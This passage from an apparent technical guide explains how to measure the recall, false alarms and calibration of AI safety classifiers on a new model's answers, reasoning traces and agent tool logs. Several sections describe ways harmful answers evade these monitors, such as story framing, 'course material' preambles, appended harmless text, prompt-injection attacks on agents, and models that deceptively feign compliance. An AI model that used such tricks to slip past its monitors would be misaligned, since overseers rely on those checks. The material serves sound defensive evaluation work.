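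Another way to save effort is to label only the answers that the classifier flags. This measures precision but not recall, because every miss is among the unflagged answers. Labelling a random sample of those as well gives only a rough estimate of recall. In the same example, suppose the classifier also flags 69 harmless answers, which leaves 6,805 unflagged. The labellers check 1,000 of these and find 2 harmful ones. The best estimate is about 14 misses and a recall of 90%. But finding 2 in 1,000 is also consistent with anywhere from about 2 to 49 misses, which would put recall between 72% and 99%.

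The operator can narrow this range by labelling every output that at least one of several other classifiers flags, but should still sample the rest, because different classifiers miss some of the same harmful content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four classifiers with human labels and reports several kinds of harmful request on which the classifiers agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

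### How many answers the test needs

If recall is near r and the operator wants to know it to within d in either direction, with 95% confidence, the number of harmful answers needed is approximately

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

To estimate a recall near 90% to within 5 points, the operator needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 harmful answers. The number of prompts needed is 139 divided by the share of prompts that the model answers harmfully. If that share is 2%, the operator needs about 7,000 prompts.

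| Expected recall | Margin | Harmful answers needed | Prompts if 2% of answers are harmful | Prompts if 20% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ±5 points | 139 | 6,950 | 695 |
| 90% | ±3 points | 385 | 19,250 | 1,925 |
| 90% | ±2 points | 865 | 43,250 | 4,325 |
| 80% | ±5 points | 246 | 12,300 | 1,230 |

The test requires the most answers for the safest guarded models, because so few of their answers are harmful. Prompts that elicit harm more often reduce the number needed, as the last column shows. The false-positive rate is much easier to measure. The 6,860 harmless answers in the earlier example are enough to estimate a 1% rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

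Comparing two guarded models takes more data than measuring one. Two recall estimates based on 139 answers each can differ by 7 points by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 80%, the operator needs about 200 harmful answers from each model.

The outputs used to test the classifier should be answers to many different requests. Ten answers to one request will probably be similar, and the classifier is likely to get most of them right or most of them wrong, so they give far less information about its accuracy than ten answers to ten requests.

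### Nine classifiers on ten models' answers

Liu and colleagues, whose Llama2 result was mentioned earlier, ran a broad test of this kind. They took 602 labelled answers to jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing language models, and grouped the answers by the model that wrote them. They dropped the smallest groups, which left 540 answers from ten models, and ran nine classifiers on each model's answers.

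Nvidia's Aegis-Guard has a Defensive version, which treats content labelled "needs caution" as unsafe, and a Permissive version, which treats it as safe. The two HarmBench classifiers are meant for detecting successful jailbreaks. Like MD-Judge, they judge only answers. The table gives each classifier's lowest and highest F1 in per cent, the model that wrote the answers in each case, and the range of the classifier's calibration error, defined later in this section.

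| Classifier | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.4 (Llama2) | 74.6 (Koala) | 10.5–49.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.0 (OpenChat) | 88.9 (Qwen) | 5.8–39.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0 (Llama2) | 91.2 (Starling) | 17.1–36.5 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 31.2 (Llama2) | 89.3 (Zephyr) | 22.2–40.8 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 33.3 (Llama2) | 83.3 (Starling) | 17.4–36.3 |
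| HarmBench-Llama | 70.6 (Llama2) | 100.0 (Qwen) | 6.4–26.7 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 80.0 (Llama2) | 100.0 (Qwen) | 3.0–30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 55.6 (Llama2) | 92.6 (Zephyr) | 14.4–26.2 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 (Llama2) | 94.5 (Zephyr) | 9.2–37.3 |

Aegis-Guard-Defensive is the extreme case, since it would have seemed like a good classifier if tested only on Zephyr's answers and useless if tested only on Llama2's.

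Liu and colleagues suggest that the spread comes from training on a single model's answers. Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard were each trained on answers from a single source, which for Aegis-Guard was Mistral, while WildGuard and the HarmBench classifiers were trained on answers from a wider range of models. The results give this some support. WildGuard varied least, and Aegis-Guard-Defensive did best on Zephyr, a fine-tuned Mistral model.

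However, WildGuard and MD-Judge also did best on Zephyr, and eight of the nine classifiers, including the Llama-trained Llama Guard, did worst on Llama2. This suggests that the base rate explains the differences, since Llama2 probably refused more of the jailbreaks than the other models.

### How the base rate changes F1

If a classifier has recall r and false-positive rate f, and a share b of the answers is harmful, then

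F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f(1 − b)/b)

The last term grows as harm becomes rarer, because false alarms on the many harmless answers begin to outnumber the correct flags. The next table shows this for a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, checking 10,000 answers.

| Base rate | Harmful answers | Correctly flagged | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 0.92 |
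| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 475 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 0.26 |

The classifier is equally good in every row. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) give an example from real data in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. Most of their texts had a toxicity score, and they varied the threshold above which a text counted as harmful while keeping the classifiers' verdicts the same. Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 81.9% when 90.6% of the texts counted as harmful to 49.4% when about a quarter did, even though its recall rose from 71.2% to 92.3%.

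The effect is large enough to produce the spread that Liu and colleagues found. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on every model's answers would have an F1 of 31% if 7% of the answers were harmful and 90% if 75% were. Aegis-Guard-Defensive's scores span almost exactly that range, so they could have varied this much even if it judged all ten models' text equally well. The paper gives the number of answers from each model but not how many were harmful, so this remains a conjecture.

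Base rates could also explain why the better classifiers varied less. With a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, F1 falls only from 96% to 82% as the base rate drops from 50% to 5%, whereas in the table it falls from 92% to 63%. WildGuard's narrow range may therefore be due mostly to its general accuracy rather than to the variety of its source models. The HarmBench classifiers are even weaker evidence for the benefits of variety, because their developers had used these 602 answers as a validation set.

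Still, the base rate can't be the only cause. In the formula, F1 always rises with the base rate b, so if the ten models had differed in nothing else, all nine classifiers' F1 scores would have put them in the same order. But Llama Guard had its highest F1 on Koala's answers, where WildGuard had its second lowest. Either the classifiers handle some models' text differently, or the differences are due to chance.

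Chance could explain much of these results. The smallest group had only 33 answers (from Zephyr) and the largest only 69 (from Llama2), so none of the ten groups was large enough to estimate recall to within 5 points. Llama2 may have given very few harmful answers. HarmBench-Llama's F1 of 70.6% on that group would result from 6 correct flags and 5 errors, or a multiple of those counts. If the counts were 6 and 5, one more error would have lowered the F1 to 66.7%.

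All ten models date from 2023, so the individual scores are mainly of historical interest. The experiment is more useful for showing that F1 is a poor measure for comparing guarded models, because it depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the guarded model's behaviour.

Recall and the false-positive rate, reported separately, do not have this defect, and they also show which kind of error a classifier tends to make. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as classifiers on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. Gemma-2-9B and gpt-4.1-mini had similar accuracy (82.7% and 84.7%), but Gemma flagged 27.2% of the harmless texts and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% and missed 24.9%. Which model an operator would prefer depends on how many false alarms they can tolerate.

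### Calibration error

Some operators use the classifier's score as a probability, for example by sending answers to a human reviewer when the classifier is less than 70% sure. This works only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that verdicts with a stated confidence of 70% are right about 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts N verdicts into M bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts:

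ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of verdicts in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts that fall into two bins. The first has 80 verdicts, with an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 85%. The second has 20, with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 65%. The calibration error is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5, or 10.6 percentage points.

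Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. On four public sets of answers, every classifier averaged above that, from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for HarmBench-Llama. Many were overconfident. Most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a stated confidence of over 90%.

Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the answers, as the earlier table shows. Llama Guard's calibration error was 49.4% on Solar's answers and 10.5% on Llama2's, even though its F1 was lowest on Llama2's. This fits the base-rate explanation. If Llama2 mostly refused, Llama Guard could have labelled most of its answers "safe", confidently and correctly. That would lower the calibration error without raising F1, which ignores correct "safe" verdicts. Aegis-Guard-Defensive, by contrast, had both its highest calibration error and its lowest F1 on Llama2's answers, perhaps because it flagged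 many of the refusals.

The calibration errors for single models are probably too high, because Liu and colleagues spread as few as 33 answers over 15 bins. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has two verdicts in a bin, both at 80% confidence, the observed accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then at least 20 points, and 26 points on average. Partly for this reason, Hu pools the items from seven datasets before computing calibration error.

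Liu and colleagues tried to repair calibration without retraining. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. If z is the raw score for "unsafe" minus the raw score for "safe", the adjusted probability of "unsafe" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers a predicted probability of 97% to 85%. It doesn't change the order of the answers or the verdict at a threshold of 0.5, so it can't recover any misses at that threshold.

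Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The operator first gives the classifier a blank prompt and a blank answer to measure its bias toward "safe" or "unsafe". On this blank input, Aegis-Guard-Defensive gave "safe" a probability of only 29.4%. For each real input, the operator then divides the probability of each verdict by that verdict's probability on the blank input, and rescales the results to add up to one. If Aegis-Guard-Defensive gave a real answer a 60% probability of being unsafe, the corrected figure would be 38%, and at a threshold of 0.5 the verdict would change from unsafe to safe.

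Neither method improved calibration much on the ten models' answers. Temperature scaling lowered the average calibration error of eight classifiers by at most 2.7 points and slightly raised MD-Judge's. Contextual calibration lowered it for Llama Guard (31.7% to 28.6%) and Aegis-Guard-Defensive (31.4% to 27.3%) but raised it for the other seven. MD-Judge's rose from 21.2% to 39.3%. Contextual calibration did better on prompts, where it helped five of the six classifiers that can judge them, though most improved only a little.

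Temperature scaling may have helped so little because the temperature came from the wrong data. Liu and colleagues chose it on XSTest, a small set of prompts, and applied it to everything else. For each of six general-purpose models, Hu chose a temperature on half of the test items and applied it to the other half, which cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. These models were not dedicated safety classifiers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an operator should choose the temperature on labelled answers from the new guarded model, which the test will already have produced.

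A classifier can also look well calibrated overall and still be poorly calibrated on individual models. After temperature scaling, Llama Guard 3 had a calibration error of 8.8% on all the HarmBench answers together but averaged 25.8% when the ten models were measured separately. Small bins explain part of that difference, and overconfidence on one model's answers may also have cancelled underconfidence on another's in the combined figure. An operator guarding one model gets no benefit from such cancelling.

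### Newer results by model

Few results from 2025 and 2026 are broken down by the model that wrote the answers, but those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are. The paper tests four classifiers (Aegis-Guard, Llama Guard 3, a HarmBench classifier and JailJudge) on answers from Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-32B. The models received HarmBench requests either directly or through one of four attacks. The comparison uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for every pairing of model and attack, so the base rate can't explain any differences.

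The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's, where guessing would give 50%. Averaged over everything else, the smaller models' answers were slightly harder to judge than the larger models'. A different threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge's AUC on Llama-3.1-8B's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where chance is 0.5.

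These very poor numbers come from unusually hard cases. People labelled only answers that another classifier, StrongREJECT, had flagged. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the set, and plain refusals, which are easy to judge, would mostly have been filtered out. The 13-point gap between the two models is also not much more than chance could produce, since the balanced set has an average of 137 answers for each pairing. I take these results as modest evidence that the choice of model affects the classifier's performance even at a fixed base rate, and as no evidence about accuracy on ordinary traffic.

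MLCommons has the data for a larger comparison. Its jailbreak benchmark uses a group of language models to judge answers. Maple and colleagues checked this evaluator against human labels on answers from 12 systems. It missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. Maple and colleagues warn that the error may vary between systems, but they don't report it for each system.

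Their other results show that the false-positive rate did vary. In the benchmark itself, the evaluator flagged 18.65% of eight systems' answers to jailbreaks. With a false-positive rate of 37.9%, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, even if none had been harmful. Its false-positive rate on those eight systems must therefore have been less than half the rate on the labelled sample, unless it missed more than four fifths of the harmful answers, which is hard to believe. The most likely reason is that the two sets contained different mixtures of answers, for example more plain refusals in the benchmark. An operator who relied on the published 37.9% would have badly overestimated the false alarms.

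### Why public scores cannot replace the test

Published scores for safety classifiers can't easily replace labelling the new model's outputs, and the largest recent comparison shows some of the reasons. Harsh and colleagues ran 14 open classifiers on 79,331 texts from four public datasets. Recall ranged from 84.0% for the 4B version of Qwen3Guard to 15.8% for MetaHateBERT, a small hate-speech classifier. Size made little difference. The 12B Llama Guard 4 caught 33.3% of the harmful texts, and the 20B gpt-oss-safeguard caught 24.9%.

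The overall ranking conceals large differences between datasets.

| Classifier | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 100.0 | 54.6 | 80.1 | 94.8 |
| WildGuard | 100.0 | 100.0 | 66.6 | 93.1 |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 99.0 | 100.0 | 62.4 | 85.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 22.0 | 63.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 80.6 | 83.1 | 20.2 | 36.3 |

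The figures are recall in per cent. RealToxicityPrompts supplied 85% of the texts, so it largely determined the ranking. It consists of fragments of ordinary web text with automatically generated toxicity scores, and a policy that tolerates rudeness would allow many of them. Qwen3Guard ranked first overall but last of these five on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests. Its first place also depended on counting its "controversial" label as unsafe. If that label had been counted as safe, its recall would have been 46.8% and it would have ranked tenth.

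Harsh and colleagues tested the classifiers only on prompts, so their results don't measure how the classifiers handle a guarded model's answers. Many of the answers in public datasets were written by a few old models. According to Liu and colleagues, the answers in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B, and those in SafeRLHF, another common dataset, came from three Alpaca models. Half or more of the answers in their samples from these datasets were unsafe. A high F1 on BeaverTails therefore shows that a classifier can judge Alpaca-7B's answers at a base rate of unsafe answers that few operators will see.

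Averages can also hide opposite weaknesses. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares seven classifiers on Chinese answers. All seven missed most of the unsafe answers written as acrostics, and one, PolyGuard, also wrongly flagged nearly all the safe answers to several role-play prompts.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a score can rise when the test data resemble the training data, as they usually do in developers' own tests. He trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations, using 18 public datasets. When he trained and tested on different parts of the same datasets, AUC was 0.996. When he tested on each dataset in turn after training on the other 17, AUC was 0.912. The loss varied widely between datasets. Among the six with official test sets, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on one and by 25.4 on another.

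The gap may arise because a classifier can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the source was often enough to get the label right, and a separate classifier identified the source of a prompt 96.6% of the time. Fomin does not claim to have proved that this caused the gap, because removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed the AUC. His classifiers also read activations and judged prompts, so the gap may be a different size for classifiers that read answers as text.

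The operator's own test carries the same risk. If an operator adjusts a classifier using answers to one collection of jailbreaks, the final measurement should use answers to prompts from a different collection.

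## Testing kinds of output the classifier has not seen

A random sample of the new model's outputs mostly tests the classifier on common kinds of output. If 5% of the model's harmful answers contain code, a test set of 139 harmful answers will include about seven of them, too few to reveal that the classifier misses most harmful code. The operator can list the ways the new model's outputs differ from the classifier's training texts and build a small test for each.

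### Listing the differences

To make the list, the operator can read a few hundred of the new model's outputs alongside the classifier's published training examples, or alongside the old model's outputs if the developers published none. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, name six ways in which a classifier's inputs can differ, which make a useful checklist:

- what the classifier has to judge (a request, an answer, a whole conversation or an agent's behaviour);
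- the form of the interaction (one turn, many turns or a series of tool calls);
- who acts (a user, an assistant, or one or more agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account);
- how much of the context the classifier receives;
- whether the policy is fixed or comes with the input;
- the format (plain text, a chat transcript or a structured log).

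This list leaves out language, writing style and how far an answer complies with a harmful request, so the operator should add those.

Each difference needs only a small test at first. The operator takes, say, 30 harmful answers that the classifier already flags, changes one feature of each, checks that the new versions are still harmful, and runs the classifier on them. To test tool use, the operator could turn an answer that reveals a customer's address into a log in which an agent emails the address to a stranger. Since the classifier flagged all 30 originals, nearly every miss is due to the change. Doing the same with harmless answers reveals new false positives.

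Thirty cases are too few to tell a miss rate of 5% from one of 10%, but enough to tell 10% from 60%. If the classifier misses 18 of the 30, the true rate for such cases is probably between about 40% and 75%. If it misses none, the rate is probably below 10%.

Rewritten cases are artificial, so if the classifier misses many outputs of one kind, it should be tested again on outputs of that kind that the model produced. Common kinds should usually come first, because a kind that makes up only 1% of harmful outputs can add at most 1 percentage point to the overall miss rate. A rare kind may still deserve priority if a single miss would be very dangerous.

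### Reasoning traces

Whether a reasoning trace needs checking depends mainly on who can read it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reasoning Shield* that almost all providers of reasoning models showed the traces to users. Harmful instructions in a trace are as useful to a reader as they would be in the answer. The same is true if the application passes the trace to another company's software or stores it where customers can find it.

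If nobody outside can read the trace, checking the answer is enough to control what users receive. Blocking on the trace could even do harm. In an example from *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model describes ways to do this in its trace but refuses in its answer. With the trace hidden, the user sees only a proper refusal, so there is nothing to block. Unsafe reasoning in a hidden trace still makes an unsafe answer more likely, but it seems better to respond with a closer check of the answer than to block it outright.

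Li and colleagues ran a pilot study of how well existing classifiers judge traces. They gave four commercial models (Doubao-Seed-1.6, Grok-3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7) questions from four safety datasets and collected 800 answers and 800 traces, about half of them unsafe. Three experts labelled each item by majority vote. The table gives F1 in per cent for three of the models, first on answers and then on traces.

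| Classifier | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 36.4 → 13.0 | 37.0 → 15.9 | 42.1 → 6.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 41.9 → 11.3 | 39.0 → 37.3 | 48.5 → 36.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29.5 → 13.1 | 29.7 → 29.5 | 56.9 → 44.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.3 → 23.0 | 34.9 → 18.9 | 44.7 → 29.3 |
| WildGuard | 53.9 → 21.4 | 65.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 53.4 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 21.3 → 3.5 | 43.6 → 37.1 | 57.9 → 52.3 |

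All 18 scores fell, and since about half of each model's items were unsafe, the base rate can't be the main reason. The scores on answers were already poor. If Llama Guard 4 raised no false alarms, its F1 of 45.3% on Claude's answers would mean it caught about 29% of the unsafe ones, and its F1 of 23.0% on Claude's traces would mean it caught about 13%. Policy mismatch may partly explain the low scores, because Li and colleagues' categories include political risks and economic harm.

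The scores fell most on Claude's traces, which were short, with a median of 182 tokens. Even on those of 128 tokens or fewer, the classifiers' recall was only between 4% and 36%. Length therefore does not seem to explain the misses, even though traces are usually much longer than answers. When Li and colleagues read Claude's traces, they found that it had framed harmful requests as medical or workplace-safety education while keeping details that someone could misuse.

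The length of the output also affects detection. Li and colleagues cut 200 traces into windows of 100 tokens and counted a trace as unsafe if the classifier flagged any window. This raised Llama Guard 4's F1 from 50.7% to 76.7% and WildGuard's from 63.9% to 85.3%. An operator can use the same method as a test. If the classifier flags a passage on its own but not inside the full trace, the surrounding text is causing the miss. Using windows permanently takes more computation and produces more false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless windows, independently of each other, would flag 26% of harmless traces of 3,000 tokens.

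Better instructions can also help a classifier that accepts them. GPT-4o's F1 on traces from commercial models rose from 65.6% to 80.2% when Li and colleagues replaced Llama Guard 3's prompt with one that explained how to judge a trace step by step.

Li and colleagues also measured transfer directly, using ReasoningShield, a classifier they trained on 7,000 traces from four open models. The 3B version had an F1 of 91.8% on new traces from those models and 81.4% on traces from the four commercial ones. Unfamiliar source models probably don't explain the whole drop, because Llama Guard 4, which they had not trained on either group, also fell, from 56.2% to 33.7%. The commercial models' traces seem either to be harder to judge in general or to include fewer unsafe ones.

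Wu and colleagues tested 18 classifiers separately on prompts, traces and final answers. They gave 1,993 English and Chinese prompts to Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and edited versions of both that seldom refuse, and kept 5,000 complete outputs. Three other language models labelled each part by majority vote. The classifiers' average F1 was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on answers and 66.3% on traces. Traces and answers had almost the same share of unsafe items (46% and 45%), so the classifiers probably are less accurate on traces than on answers. The last two columns of the table divide the traces by the family of the model that produced them.

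| Classifier | Prompts | Answers | Traces | Qwen3's traces | Gemma 4's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.5 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 58.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5 | 62.9 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 50.2 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 60.5 | 57.9 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 53.1 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 69.9 | 59.6 | 55.7 | 66.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 87.0 | 81.4 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.4 | 83.6 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 76.1 |
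| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88.3 | 86.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 83.0 |

YuFeng-XGuard is a 2026 classifier from Alibaba. WildGuard scored within 2 points of it on prompts but almost 25 points below it on traces, so a good score on prompts does not reliably predict a good score on traces.

WildGuard scored 11 points higher on Gemma's traces than on Qwen's, while ShieldGemma scored 10 points lower. A difference in base rate alone would have moved both scores in the same direction, so at least one of the classifiers must handle the two families' text differently. ShieldGemma did worse on Gemma's traces even though Google built it on Gemma 2, and Qwen3Guard did no better on Qwen's, so sharing a family with the model that wrote the traces didn't help either classifier. For the three strongest classifiers in the table, scores on the two families differed by less than 2 points.

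### Tool use and written policies

An agent can do harm while writing nothing that looks harmful. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an inbox, and the agent might also forward a confidential file to an outside address. Its final message, "Here is your summary", is harmless. The leak can be caught only if the application gives the classifier the record of tool calls and the classifier can interpret it.

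Pham and colleagues tested classifiers on three kinds of input that most developers of chat classifiers don't train for. ATBench contains long records of agents using tools. In PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, the classifier gets a written policy and must decide whether something violates it. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Classifier | Main training material | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
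|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Chat | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | Chat | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | Chat | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | Agent records | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | Written policies | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| UniGuard (0.6B) | Chat and agent records | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

The chat classifiers failed almost completely on agent records. Qwen3Guard-0.6B had a calibration error of 49 points on them, as one would expect if it confidently labelled nearly everything safe and about half the records were unsafe. A larger version of Qwen3Guard did no better. PolicyGuard also failed on agent records, so specialised training on one unfamiliar kind of input does not necessarily help with another.

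F1 scores in the 60s are harder to interpret because flagging every item in a set that is half unsafe gives 67%. Llama Guard 3's 59.5% on PolicyGuardBench is therefore weak evidence that it can apply a written policy. UniGuard, which is Qwen3Guard-0.6B retrained on 1,000 cases, each written in several formats, improved greatly on agent records. This suggests that the unfamiliar format caused much of Qwen3Guard's original failure, but heavy flagging could produce a similar score.

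An operator can check whether a classifier uses a written policy by running the same record under one policy that forbids the action and another that allows it, which should change the verdict. Rewording a policy without altering its meaning should leave the verdict the same, but often it doesn't. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compares such rewordings with rerunning the same judge with the wording unchanged. For all four language models tested, the odds of a changed verdict were between 2.4 and 16.3 times as high with a rewording. An operator comparing two guarded models should therefore keep the wording of the policy fixed.

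Few studies keep one guard and change the agent it protects. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, did so with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B and SpaceXAI's Grok-4.3. Their guard uses Gemma-4-26B, with a separate prompt for each kind of check, to look for injected instructions and for tool calls that the user didn't ask for. It also checks messages between agents against written descriptions of each agent's role, and applies fixed rules about which agents may contact each other. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded without the guard and then with it. (For OmniLeak the figure is the average severity of the leak.)

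| Attack set | GPT-5.6-Terra | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena (instructions that spread between agents) | 24.0 → 11.0 | 40.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 26.6 |
| AgentLeak (leaks of private data) | 23.1 → 5.0 | 24.9 → 3.8 | 42.8 → 17.0 |
| ASB (malicious tool calls) | 44.6 → 13.2 | 43.4 → 11.9 | 70.8 → 13.8 |
| OmniLeak (leaks from a database) | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 16.3 → 0.1 |
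| OverThink (decoys that waste reasoning) | 34.5 → 0.0 | 36.6 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| TAMAS (compromised or colluding agents) | 7.6 → 2.5 | 15.2 → 5.6 | 33.2 → 8.5 |
| **All attacks** | **27.1 → 4.8** | **30.6 → 4.2** | **30.9 → 8.8** |

The guard stopped 82% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra, 86% for Muse-Glimmer and 72% for Grok. Much of the gap between Grok and the other two comes from OverThink, which supplied 35% of the attacks. The guard stopped all of these for the other two models, but they failed against Grok even without it. Without OverThink, the reductions are 68%, 76% and 71%, so the guard worked about as well with Grok as with the others. About twice as many attacks still succeeded against Grok (14%, compared with 7% and 6%), because more succeeded against it without the guard.

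Delimiter, a defence that depends on the acting model's own behaviour, transferred less well than the separate guard. It marks text from outside sources so that the acting model will treat it as data and not as instructions. On ASB, Delimiter cut successful attacks by 66% for GPT-5.6-Terra and 79% for Muse-Glimmer but only 19% for Grok. The separate guard cut them by 70% to 81% for all three.

These figures are encouraging for moving a guard between agents, but they don't measure a classifier's recall. They cover a whole system of prompts and rules, and an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the guard. The fixed rules by themselves lowered GPT-5.6-Terra's overall rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%, so most of the protection came from the checks that read text. Overall scores on harmless tasks fell by only 0.5 to 1.6 points.

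### Partial compliance and refusals

Many answers neither clearly refuse nor comply. A model might write, "I can't explain how to open your neighbour's lock by raking the pins with a bent paperclip." This is a refusal, but it repeats the request's alarming words and may give a useful hint. Another model might warn that burglary is illegal and then give full instructions. A classifier that relies on alarming words may flag the first answer, and one that relies on the tone of a refusal may miss the second.

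People and language models also disagree about how much help makes an answer harmful. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had 21 open models answer prompts from four benchmarks and used two judges from different families, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, to label the answers. The judges' estimates of how often each model refused harmless requests had a correlation of 0.990, but their estimates of how often each model complied harmfully had a correlation of only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B on a hate speech benchmark, both judges put the rate of needless refusals at about 9%, but their estimates of harmful compliance were 0.11% and 1.12%. The judges disagreed mainly about answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning at the start.

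One of the two researchers reviewed 50 of the disagreements and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. These counts overlap, but a person can't agree with both judges on a label they disagree about. The review must have used a looser standard for agreement than for disagreement, so it doesn't show which judge is better.

Borderline answers can make a classifier seem to get worse when the guarded model changes. Suppose it flags 95 of 100 clearly harmful answers and 10 of 40 borderline ones. Its recall is 95% if borderline answers count as harmless and 75% if they count as harmful. A new model that hedges more will produce more borderline answers, so how they are counted will affect recall more. It is best to decide how to count them before comparing models, label them separately, and report recall both ways.

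The operator can write four answers to each harmful request: a plain refusal, a refusal that restates the request, a refusal followed by real help, and real help with a disclaimer. The classifier should normally pass the first two, and it should flag the last two. If it treats all four alike, it is probably classifying the prompt rather than the answer. If it passes every answer that begins with a refusal, it is probably relying on the opening words. An exchange classifier, which sees the whole conversation, may resolve some cases, but the operator still needs a clear rule about partial help.

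An answer can also sound more harmful than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes earlier research on "strategic dishonesty", in which a model appears to comply but writes something deceptive. For example, it might give instructions with invented steps. A classifier may flag these instructions although they don't work, and labellers without expert knowledge may make the same mistake.

### Answer style

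Two studies changed only the style of an answer and measured whether the classifier's verdict changed. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) took 100 labelled answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports and stories. People who had not seen the original labels gave the rewritten answers the same labels at least 99% of the time.

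Formatting answers as bullet points made little difference, but three of the four classifiers missed more harmful answers when they were written as stories. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer but flagged more harmless stories. The exact figures are uncertain because the test included only 50 harmful answers. WildGuard's increase, for example, is from one miss to six. In a separate experiment, Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless answer after each harmful one, and WildGuard missed all 50. They designed this as an attack, but a model that tends to write long answers could produce something similar by accident.

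*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added a fixed sentence or passage before or after each of 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals from four older models, without changing the answers themselves. An opening that presented the answer as material for a university course made Llama Guard 4 reverse 12.3% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts. A brief refusal before the harmful text reversed 8.3%. No addition reversed more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts, which is less than the 1.5% of answers on which its verdict changed when it was run again on the same text.

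The effect can depend on which model wrote the answer. GPT-4o-mini, which Zhou and colleagues used as a general-purpose judge, reversed 19.9% of its correct verdicts after the brief refusal. The rate was 8% for answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 26% for those by Llama-2-7B and 39% for those by Vicuna-13B. Llama Guard 4's reversal rate after the university opening varied much less across these models, from 10% to 15%. A shorter instruction to ignore tone and judge only usable harmful content cut GPT-4o-mini's reversals from 19.9% to 1.7%. Operators whose classifier accepts instructions should try this before retraining it.

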